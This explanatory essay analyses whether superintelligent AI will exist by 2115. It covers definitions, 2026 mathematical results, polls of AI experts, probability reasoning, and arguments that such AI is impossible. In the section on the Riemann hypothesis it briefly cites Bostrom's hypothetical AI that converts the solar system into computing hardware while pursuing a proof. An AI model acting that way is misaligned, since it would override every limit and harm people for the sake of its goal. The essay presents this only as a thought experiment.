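# Will superintelligent AI exist by 2115? How to judge claims that a technology will or will not arrive

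## What does the question ask, and has it already been answered?

Superintelligent AI is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual field. In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, published a calculator for estimating how much a person should worry about the risk from such AI. One question was how likely dangerous superintelligences were within a century, which means by 2115, about 89 years from now. The possible answers ranged from 90% to 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. Some people thought even the lowest option was far too high. A commenter on the blog Slate Star Codex put the chance of merely human-level AI at "maybe 1 in a million or less", and the blog's author, Scott Alexander, replied that almost nobody is entitled to such confidence.

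The commenter had picked a different event from the one in the calculator. Human-level AI (often called AGI, for artificial general intelligence) is AI that does about as well as skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Any superintelligence would meet that standard, and dangerous superintelligence is only one kind of superintelligence. So human-level AI must be at least as likely as superintelligence, and superintelligence at least as likely as the dangerous kind. Someone who gives human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance can't give either of the other two a higher one. But someone could think superintelligence nearly certain by 2115, expect it to be harmless, and still have wanted a very low number on the menu.

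### The definitions

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In an essay of the late 1990s, he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among the fields. In the definition he gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the intellect has to perform far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The older definition is stricter because it makes the comparison with the best human brains, not just with humans, and it is more explicit about abilities that no exam covers. Both require a wide margin. On a literal reading, a system that narrowly beat the best chemist at chemistry, the best diplomat at diplomacy, and so on, wouldn't qualify.

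Some current uses of the word set a lower bar than this, and others set a higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), takes it to typically mean AIs that can do "approximately all of the things better than you", which for most people is a much lower bar than the best human in each field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has a higher bar in mind. In a warning that Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Wang wrote of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

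Human-level AI has the same problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The big surveys of AI researchers use other wordings, and a different wording can move the forecast past the deadline. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, one year after the 2015 question's deadline, for the full automation of labor.

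### What would count as arrival

Suppose someone in 2115 has to rule on whether superintelligence came in time. Four choices would settle most of the hard cases.

"Practically every field" surely allows a few minor exceptions, so an AI that outclassed everyone at everything except writing limericks would still count as superintelligent. But the exceptions can't include a whole area of intellectual life, such as managing people or deciding which experiments are worth running. The definition concerns minds, so an AI could qualify without any manual skill.

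Existing is also different from being in use. Sarma and colleagues separate a system's capability from its deployment, and both from the change it makes to society, and these can come many years apart. Mowshowitz lists more things people mean by a "timeline", including the first system with some given ability, the first effect on the physical world, the moment when human decisions stop mattering, and the death of everyone. The calculator's wording was about whether there would *be* superintelligences, so one system in one laboratory is enough, even if nobody outside has heard of it. This is plausible, because AI companies already report results from models they have not released.

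Whether many AI systems can be counted together matters more now than it did in 2015. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They could have done this without any single agent being brilliant. Bostrom's book includes collective superintelligence, in which the performance belongs to the group. It seems right to include it, provided that a user can give the group a task as if it were a single system. But it is then less clear whether to compare the group with one person or with many, since humans also do their best work in groups, and it is easier to outperform the best physicist than all physicists together.

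Finally, no institution is responsible for deciding whether superintelligence has arrived. A computer can't check general wisdom as it can a mathematical proof, and the people with the most information will mostly work for companies that gain or lose by the verdict. The transition may also be gradual, with no clear date of arrival. That matters less over 89 years, because a dispute over whether superintelligence came in 2041 or 2046 wouldn't change the answer for 2115. The answer would be in real doubt only if superintelligence arrived close to the deadline, or if AI stalled for a long time just short of the threshold.

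The reading closest to the 2015 dispute is that by the end of 2115, at least one AI system anywhere, or a group of them working as one, will have greatly exceeded the best human minds in practically every intellectual field.

### Does it exist already?

In 2015, most people would have thought it silly to suggest that superintelligent AI might exist by December 2026. The question now deserves a proper answer, mainly because of mathematics.

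On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof was released without an ordinary paper, as some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Within a day, independent mathematicians had run several checkers on it and confirmed that the steps were valid. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Scientific American reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster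 math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that an internal OpenAI model had solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026), published on August 10, had described an unreleased Claude model's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which did improve a longstanding bound on a related problem. The proof followed a little over three months later.

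Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Bostrom's 2014 book describes an AI that sets out to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware in the process. The actual proof needed less computing hardware than that, which is some evidence that proving the hypothesis is a worse indicator of dangerously advanced AI than people assumed.

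Mathematics is only one field, and it differs from most intellectual work because a machine can check whether a proof is right, so a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn from each. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't reach far beyond abstract domains such as math and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and struggle to plan a wedding. The work on the Riemann hypothesis also involved a human. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The human role is a weaker objection than the narrowness of mathematics, given how much of the Navier–Stokes work the agents did. Even if AI now outdoes every living mathematician, superhuman ability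 in mathematics alone leaves nearly all of the definition unmet.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the rest. The researchers gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

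One of the strongest models on the market, from the company whose model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, still falls short of a hired freelancer on more than half of these jobs. That rules out both superintelligence and human-level AI. Companies do have stronger models than the ones they sell, but a model that falls short of freelancers on most jobs is far from greatly exceeding the best professional in every trade. Even a score of 100% would not establish superintelligence, because the index compares AI with one competent professional. It would show that AI had caught up with freelancers in remote work, but not whether it had passed the best minds in anything. The current 41.3% is no reason for comfort, since the figure a year earlier was a sixteenth of that.

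Because AI's abilities are uneven, whenever it reaches the human level in its weakest fields, it will have been far above that level in mathematics for years. Human-level AI and superintelligence may therefore arrive close together, even though the term "human-level" suggests a separate, earlier stage at which AI is about as good as people at everything.

### When the label moves

As the US government now uses the term, superintelligence already existed before the 2015 dispute began. In the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on September 29, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, so it covers the same technologies. That definition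 includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans have set.

The usage hasn't settled. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition. Giella found both terms on federal websites. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the twelve projects listed had "AI" in their names. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that Congress would reserve the new one for large language models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", which is at least an attempt to keep the older meaning.

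A forecast's usefulness depends on how its question is worded. The question "Will the US government say by 2115 that superintelligence exists?" already has the answer yes, for reasons unrelated to any machine. Specialists also use "superintelligence" loosely. Mowshowitz at one point applies it to AI that can fully automate AI research, or even do all digital tasks. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has separate names for these, SAR and TED-AI, and an SAR could be quite narrow. Anyone comparing two forecasts has to check how each defines superintelligence before comparing the dates.

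### Four ideas about probability

If superintelligence doesn't exist yet, we can only give a probability that it will by 2115. That probability is a *degree of belief*, a measure of how strongly someone expects the event given what they know. We can't find it by counting outcomes, as we could with repeated coin tosses, because the century will happen only once. Someone who puts the chance at 20% should think $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if superintelligence arrives by 2115, ignoring the long wait for payment. Two people can hold different probabilities without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

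*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A single event is weak evidence about calibration. Williams notes that in 2026 superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments) gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and then the Riemann hypothesis was solved. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one would need to see many of the superforecasters' other 10% forecasts to know whether they were overconfident.

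A *base rate* is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The Clay Institute announced its seven problems in 2000, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. One solution in about 26 years suggests a roughly 4% chance of a solution in any given year. Two more were then solved between September and November. The calculation was correct, but the *reference class*, the set of cases chosen for comparison, was out of date because it consisted of years in which people worked on the problems without much help from machines. It is harder to say whether a better class was available in January 2026, and the same difficulty arises for any technology that has never existed.

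The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. If the hazard is a constant *h*, the probability that the event happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*, because (1 − *h*)^*n* is the chance that it happens in none of them. Over the 89 years to the end of 2115, a hazard of 1% a year gives a probability of about 59%, and 0.1% a year gives about 8.5%. The commenter's one in a million, spread evenly over the century, is a hazard of about one in a hundred million a year. A single year with a hazard of one in a thousand would raise the total far above one in a million.

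## How does "impossible" differ from "unlikely by 2115"?

Anyone who uses a constant hazard rate assumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually, because however small the rate is, the probability of arrival approaches 100% over time. Many skeptics don't assume this. Some think that nobody can build superintelligence at all. Others only think that AI companies are taking the wrong approach, or that it will take several centuries. All of them may say "it isn't going to happen", but their views need different evidence and imply very different things about 2115.

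### Four claims that sound alike

The claims that people run together are these:

- No machine could ever be superintelligent.
- No method that anyone knows of could produce superintelligence.
- The method that AI companies use today will not produce it.
- Superintelligence will not exist by a given date, such as the end of 2115.

If no machine could ever be superintelligent, the other claims on the list are also true, because "no machine" covers every method, including those that nobody will think of for 500 years, and "ever" covers every date. But none of the other claims implies that superintelligence is impossible. Today's method could be hopeless and superintelligence could still arrive in 2060 by another method, or it could arrive in 2130, after the deadline.

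Failed attempts can't establish that superintelligent AI is impossible, because each failure involves one method at one time. To establish that, someone would have to find an obstacle that every possible machine would face, for instance in physics or in the theory of computation. One superintelligent machine would refute the claim of impossibility, but until there is one, the evidence against the claim is indirect. The robotics chapter of AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, concludes that there "seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to intelligent robots that perform at the human level or beyond. This specialist opinion is some evidence that such robots are possible, but not proof.

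Some arguments rule out fewer machines than they seem to. In a 2024 paper, van Rooij and coauthors say they have proved that reaching human-like intelligence by "learning from data is intractable", meaning that it would take an impractical amount of computation. The essay *Counting arguments and AI* disputes the proof, but even a sound proof would not rule out machines that get their intelligence in some other way.

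To show that no known method could work, one would have to find a fatal flaw in each. That's more manageable, but the result soon goes out of date because researchers keep developing new methods. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* dates the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, to 2017. Even a perfect review of the known methods in 2015, when the commenter gave human-level AI one chance in a million, would have missed the transformer.

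Evidence about today's method comes mostly from researchers adding computing power and data and seeing what improves. Success would prove the doubters wrong, and a plateau would support them, though plateaus can be temporary.

A claim about a date depends on all of this and also on money, politics and luck. It is the only claim on the list that waiting is sure to settle. On January 1, 2116, people will know whether superintelligence came in time, but if it didn't, they still won't know whether it is impossible.

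Sorting the claims shows which disagreements are about 2115, but it won't make everyone agree. Sarma and colleagues found that some of the disagreement over AGI timelines comes from people forecasting different things, but that much of it remains among people with similar training who look at the same data.

### Etzioni's poll of 2016

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had the AAAI poll its fellows, researchers chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. The association wrote to 193 of them and 80 replied. The poll had one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?", and quoted the older and stricter of Bostrom's two definitions of the term. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% (6 people) chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% (54) chose more than 25 years, and 25% (20) chose never.

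Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years off as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which grouped the 54 respondents who chose "more than 25 years" with the 20 who chose "never". Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, repeated the total, reporting that 92.5% thought superintelligence would never occur or was more than 25 years away. The sum is right, but it combines people who rejected the possibility with people who only expected a long wait. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes a fellow who was firmly in the second group: "Centuries most likely. But not never."

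The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the same answers would have supported the opposite headline, with three quarters of the experts calling superintelligence "inevitable". That figure is also correct, but "inevitable" is too strong, since a person can pick a date without being certain of it. The poll yields 92.5% for the skeptics and 75% for the other side because both count the 54 people who answered "more than 25 years".

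The poll is close to useless for the 2115 question. Counting from March 2016, "more than 25 years" means any time after March 2041, whether before or after 2115. The share of fellows who expected superintelligence by 2115 could therefore have been anything from 7.5% to 75%. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, complained that the question was ambiguous and the answers were coarse. His own survey, which asked AI and robotics experts about human-level AI, had "after 2100" and "never" as separate options, which is much closer to what is needed here.

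The 25% also shouldn't be read as a 25% chance that superintelligence is impossible. A fellow who was 55% sure of "never" would have ticked the same box as one who was completely sure. The question was when we *will* achieve superintelligence, so "never" was also the natural answer for anyone who thought it possible but expected a permanent ban or a catastrophe that ends the research.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

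Nine years later, the AAAI asked a larger group a different question in a survey for its 2025 report. A panel of 24 researchers, including Etzioni and Russell, wrote the report. About a fifth of the 475 survey respondents were students, and two thirds worked mainly in academia. 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Live Science described this result more narrowly, as being about large language models.

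The 76% probably isn't a share of all 475 respondents, because they could skip topics and many did. AAAI records that just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and only 31% answered those on robotics. People who care about a topic are more likely to answer questions on it, and AAAI warns about this bias in its report.

More importantly, the answer is about a method and includes no date. Someone who thinks that scaling will fail could expect AGI from some other approach in 2035, or in 2300, or never. Many respondents seem to have had another approach in mind. Of those who took the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic AI, the older style of AI that works with explicit rules and logic. People who can name what an approach lacks don't usually think the goal is impossible. Francesca Rossi, who chaired the panel, also called for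 "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger" in IBM's *Beyond big models*.

Russell's position illustrates the distinction. He told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, networks in which signals pass in one direction from input to output. In his view, these circuits represent many concepts so clumsily that they need enormous size and vast amounts of data, and still leave gaps. As an example, he said that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" programs at the board game Go. Because he was objecting to one kind of network, his criticism is consistent with the warning he and Dafoe gave in 2016 that it may be unwise to claim that a powerful technology will never arrive. Readers who saw only "dead end" in the headline might not realize this.

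The doubts about the method look weaker now than they did in March 2025. Live Science's article mentioned plateauing test scores and OpenAI's failure to release GPT-5. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have climbed steeply. Some academics think the method has already succeeded. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes a comment in *Nature* in which four of the university's scholars argue that AGI is here. She also notes that judges in a Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Passing that test is a much lower bar than human-level AI, though.

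The 76% is also hard to score because "current approaches" has no clear boundary. Live Science treated reasoning models, which use extra computing time on a question before they answer, as a promising step beyond plain scaling. If AGI comes from a very large language model with a lot of this reasoning added, both the respondents who doubted scaling and those who believed in it will be able to say they were right.

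Even if the 76% are right on any reading, researchers would still have 89 years to find another approach, in a field whose main design is nine years old. The 76% being right would be a reason to expect superintelligence later, but only a weak reason to expect that it won't exist by 2115.

### Putting "never" into the formula

Let *q* be the chance that superintelligence can never be achieved, by any method. If it can't be achieved, the chance that it exists by 2115 is zero, so only the remaining 1 − *q* contributes anything:

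P(by 2115) = (1 − *q*) × P(by 2115 if achievable)

Only the claim that no machine could ever be superintelligent belongs in *q*. Doubts about today's method, the known methods or the pace of progress belong in the other factor. Disappointing language models are therefore not a reason to raise *q*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *q* = 10% and that superintelligence, if achievable, has a 90% chance of arriving by 2115. The overall chance that it arrives by 2115 is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The remaining 19% is made up of a 10% chance that superintelligence is impossible and a 9% chance that it is possible but arrives after 2115.

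Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence is impossible, but thinks it has a 90% chance of arriving by 2115 if it is possible, gives it a 9% chance overall. Someone who has no doubt that it is possible could also arrive at 9%, by thinking there is a 91% chance that it will take longer than 89 years. They agree about 2115 but disagree about whether superintelligence is likely to arrive later. A breakthrough that made it look much closer should change the second person's estimate a lot, but perhaps change the first person's very little if they believe that no machine could be superintelligent.

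### Waiting as evidence

*q* should change as the years go by. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) uses the example of a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any of them. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that it is in the desk falls to 67%. After seven, it falls to 33%. The chance falls because each empty drawer rules out one place in the desk where the letter could have been, without ruling out anywhere else.

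Years without superintelligence work like empty drawers. Keep the illustrative inputs and add another, that half of the achievable cases would have arrived by the end of 2050. Out of 100 cases:

| | Starting point | Nothing by the end of 2050 | Nothing by the end of 2115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never achievable | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Arrives by 2050 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrives 2051–2115 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Arrives after 2115 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
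| Cases left | 100 | 55 | 19 |
| *q* | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| Chance of arrival by 2115 | 81% | 65% | 0% |

If 2050 passes without superintelligence, 55 cases are left and 10 of them are impossible, so *q* rises from 10% to about 18%. The chance of arrival by 2115 falls to 36 in 55, or about 65%, which is a smaller drop than one might expect after 24 years without superintelligence. Even if it still hadn't arrived by the end of 2115, the chances that it was impossible or merely late would be about even.

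How far *q* moves depends on how likely one thought an arrival was in the meantime. If someone had given superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it is achievable, its absence in 2050 would raise *q* from 10% to just 10.5%. The same applies to the past. The long wait since researchers began promising thinking machines in the 1950s counts against confident predictions of an early arrival. People sometimes cite it to argue that the machines are never coming, but it is weak evidence against the view that the work would take a century or more.

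The desk differs from technology because it has a fixed number of drawers. As each drawer turns out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, but the chance that it is in the *next* drawer rises, from 10% for the first to 33% for the last, because fewer drawers remain. Technology has no final year by which it must arrive. If the hazard rate is constant in the achievable cases, the overall chance of arrival in the coming year falls slowly with each empty year, as *q* takes up more of the remaining probability. A long wait is therefore no reason to say that superintelligence is "due".

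Falk and colleagues also consider a searcher who starts out certain, like Sherlock Holmes in a story where he knows that a pearl is inside one of six plaster busts. He stays certain no matter how many empty busts he finds. By the same arithmetic, no delay could change a *q* of exactly 0%, and no progress could change a *q* of exactly 100%.

The table accounts only for the fact that superintelligent AI has not arrived by 2050, and people then would know much more than that. If AI by then were far better than the best humans in all but two or three fields, raising *q* to 18% would be unreasonable, and most people would lower it. If AI had stayed at its 2027 level for two decades despite heavy spending and many new ideas, 18% might well be too low.

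## Has anyone shown that superintelligent AI is impossible?

No, but several people have published serious arguments that machines can't match the human mind. A realistic value for *q*, the chance that nobody can ever build superintelligence, depends on how strong those arguments are. Even a correct one might not show that superintelligence is impossible, because most of them are about whether a machine could do everything that a human mind does, or do it in a human way, and a superintelligence might not need to do either.

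### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic has a true formula it cannot prove. A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms. Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove this formula, the formula would be false and a contradiction would follow. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the formula, so the formula is true.

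Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from this that minds are not machines. His steps are roughly these:

1. A machine has a definite set of basic operations and starting assumptions.
2. With enough time and paper, one could write these down as rules and axioms. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of some formal system.
3. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, that system has a Gödel formula, which the machine can't produce as true.
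4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true.
5. So for any machine there is something that it can't do and a mind can.

Adding the missing formula to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with a new Gödel formula. A routine that adds such formulas forever doesn't help either, because the routine also follows a rule, so the enlarged system still has a Gödel formula.

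The weak point is step 4. Gödel proved that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the formula is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. This objection goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives it as the standard reply and reports a "wide consensus" that arguments of this kind fail. Lucas's argument requires people to be able to tell, for every formal system, whether it is consistent, and they plainly can't. He himself mentions naive set theory, which was part of common sense until it turned out to contain a contradiction.

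Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", since we drop a contradiction once we notice it. He also argued that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that having to assume we are consistent doesn't make us consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which machine, and so never be able to write down their own Gödel formula.

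The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all of my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that formula, and by assumption F′ is me, which is a contradiction. So no formal system captures my reasoning. The doubtful step is "I know my reasoning is sound". *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a core objection to both Lucas and Penrose. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem, which nobody refuted until 1890. Penrose replied that only "unassailable" truths count and that mathematicians can correct the rest, but McDermott found it unclear what "unassailable" meant.

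Gödel, more careful than either of them, concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that nobody can ever solve. He believed the first, but recognized that his theorem was compatible with both. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further against Lucas and argues that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency after all, in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert originally wanted. If this is right, machines don't have the limitation that Lucas's argument requires, but the older reply to Lucas works even if the paper is wrong.

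Even if Lucas was right, superintelligent AI could still be possible. He said that he was discussing only whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and he called the question that the machine can't answer "niggling, even trivial". He accepted that a machine might outdo people in nearly all respects. An AI that greatly exceeded the best human minds at everything except recognizing that its own Gödel formula is true would still be a superintelligence. Lucas even allowed that engineers might build something so complicated that it answered Gödel questions correctly. He would have called it a mind and not a machine, but anyone judging in 2115 whether superintelligent AI exists would surely count it as AI.

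AI's mathematical results of 2026 don't refute Lucas, because he never denied that machines could find proofs inside a formal system, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is such a proof. The results are harder to reconcile with Penrose's view that mathematical understanding depends on something in physics that no computation can reproduce. If he were right, one would expect computers to master original mathematics later than most other things, but they mastered it earlier than most.

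### Minds as systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons, the strongest conclusion discussed here. They make the argument in the second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), and defend it against critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

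They argue that computers execute algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. They use "complex system" to mean one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its environment, depends on context, and has no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that nobody can obtain the model a program would need to behave intelligently in an open-ended world, and that more computing power won't change this.

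The formal part of the argument is about *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow the example of a gamble that isn't ergodic. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, so nearly every player loses about 5% a round in the long run. Machine learning has a mathematical guarantee only if the situations a system is later used in come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith think that human life never satisfies this condition, and that good results in training therefore guarantee nothing about the future.

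That is true, but the absence of a guarantee doesn't imply failure, and people have no such guarantee either. The gamble shows that one can act well in a non-ergodic process without being able to predict it. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 or 0.9, and since 1.125 × 0.9 is slightly more than 1, that player gets richer over time. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, and they are right, since the player knows the odds. Still, an intelligent agent needs only a good policy, which can be far easier to get than a full model of the world. Drawing on the theory of computation, Fortnow (2026) similarly argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that learned models can use probabilities to manage data from very complex sources, and that the models can be simpler than the process that produced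 the data.

The bigger problem is the step from "nobody can model the mind" to "nobody can build one". Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it, and parents have children without one. AI companies don't write one down either, but set up a training process and keep what works. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is still a model, and that training won't find an adequate one. They have no theorem for this, so this step of their argument rests on a judgment about what training can achieve. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics "of greater significance than the invention of the calculus". That is a very high bar, but the need for a mathematical breakthrough is an odd reason to say "never", especially now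 that machines do some of the mathematics.

Landgrebe and Smith also think that test scores exaggerate what AI can do, and some of their evidence is good. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that the models had seen those solutions in training. That would raise scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a broken test is no evidence that AGI is impossible.

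They do make a testable prediction, as they expect machines to be unable to cope with sequences of text absent from their training data. In mathematics this already looks wrong, since there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to train on. They could answer that mathematics isn't a complex system in their sense. The freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index are closer to what they have in mind, and AI's scores there have risen steeply, but each project has a brief and an end. An AI that ran a company well for several years, through events that nobody had planned for, would be much harder for them to explain, and there is no result like that yet.

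### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept much more than Lucas or Landgrebe and Smith do. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. But they say they have proved that nobody can *find* one by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

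They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She draws examples from a distribution D, each of them a situation *s* paired with something a person might do in it. From these she has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that does slightly better than chance. If B is the set of possible behaviors and B_*s* the human-like ones in situation *s*, the requirement is

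Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B_*s*] ≥ |B_*s*|/|B| + ε(*n*)

where *n* measures how complex the situations are. If there are 100 possible behaviors and 5 of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia has to beat 5% by a margin ε that doesn't shrink too fast as *n* grows. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, only with a probability that is itself not negligible.

The proof connects this task to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be hard. In that problem, one is given examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and promised that either some short, efficient program always gives the right answer or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples, test the resulting program on new ones, and repeat this several times.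 If any of the programs beat chance, she would conclude that the first case held, and if none did, the second. So a fast method for her task would also solve Hirahara's problem quickly. That problem is NP-hard, which means that it has no fast method if a standard but unproven assumption is true.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that today's systems are "decoys".

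*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. The informal argument takes D to be the distribution of human behavior, but the proof allows D to be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, including ones built from cryptographic codes that nobody can learn to predict. The proof therefore shows only that no method learns *every* such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. Human behavior is highly structured in ways that a model can use. A model of human chess moves, for instance, can start from the rules of chess.

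He illustrates the gap by replacing "human behavior" in the proof with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, and the conclusion would be that no computer can learn to label them in a reasonable time. But computers have done this well since 2012. The same substitution would also "prove" that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

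According to Guerzhoy, anyone trying to repair the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that human behavior itself is one of the hard cases, and deal with *inductive biases*, the built-in tendencies that make a learner good at some problems and bad at others. One could argue that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads, so that their behavior includes the unlearnable cases, but working memory is small and it's far from obvious that people can do this. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable. Children do learn a great deal of it from examples, though, presumably because they have the right inductive biases, so at least one kind of learner doesn't need astronomical resources.

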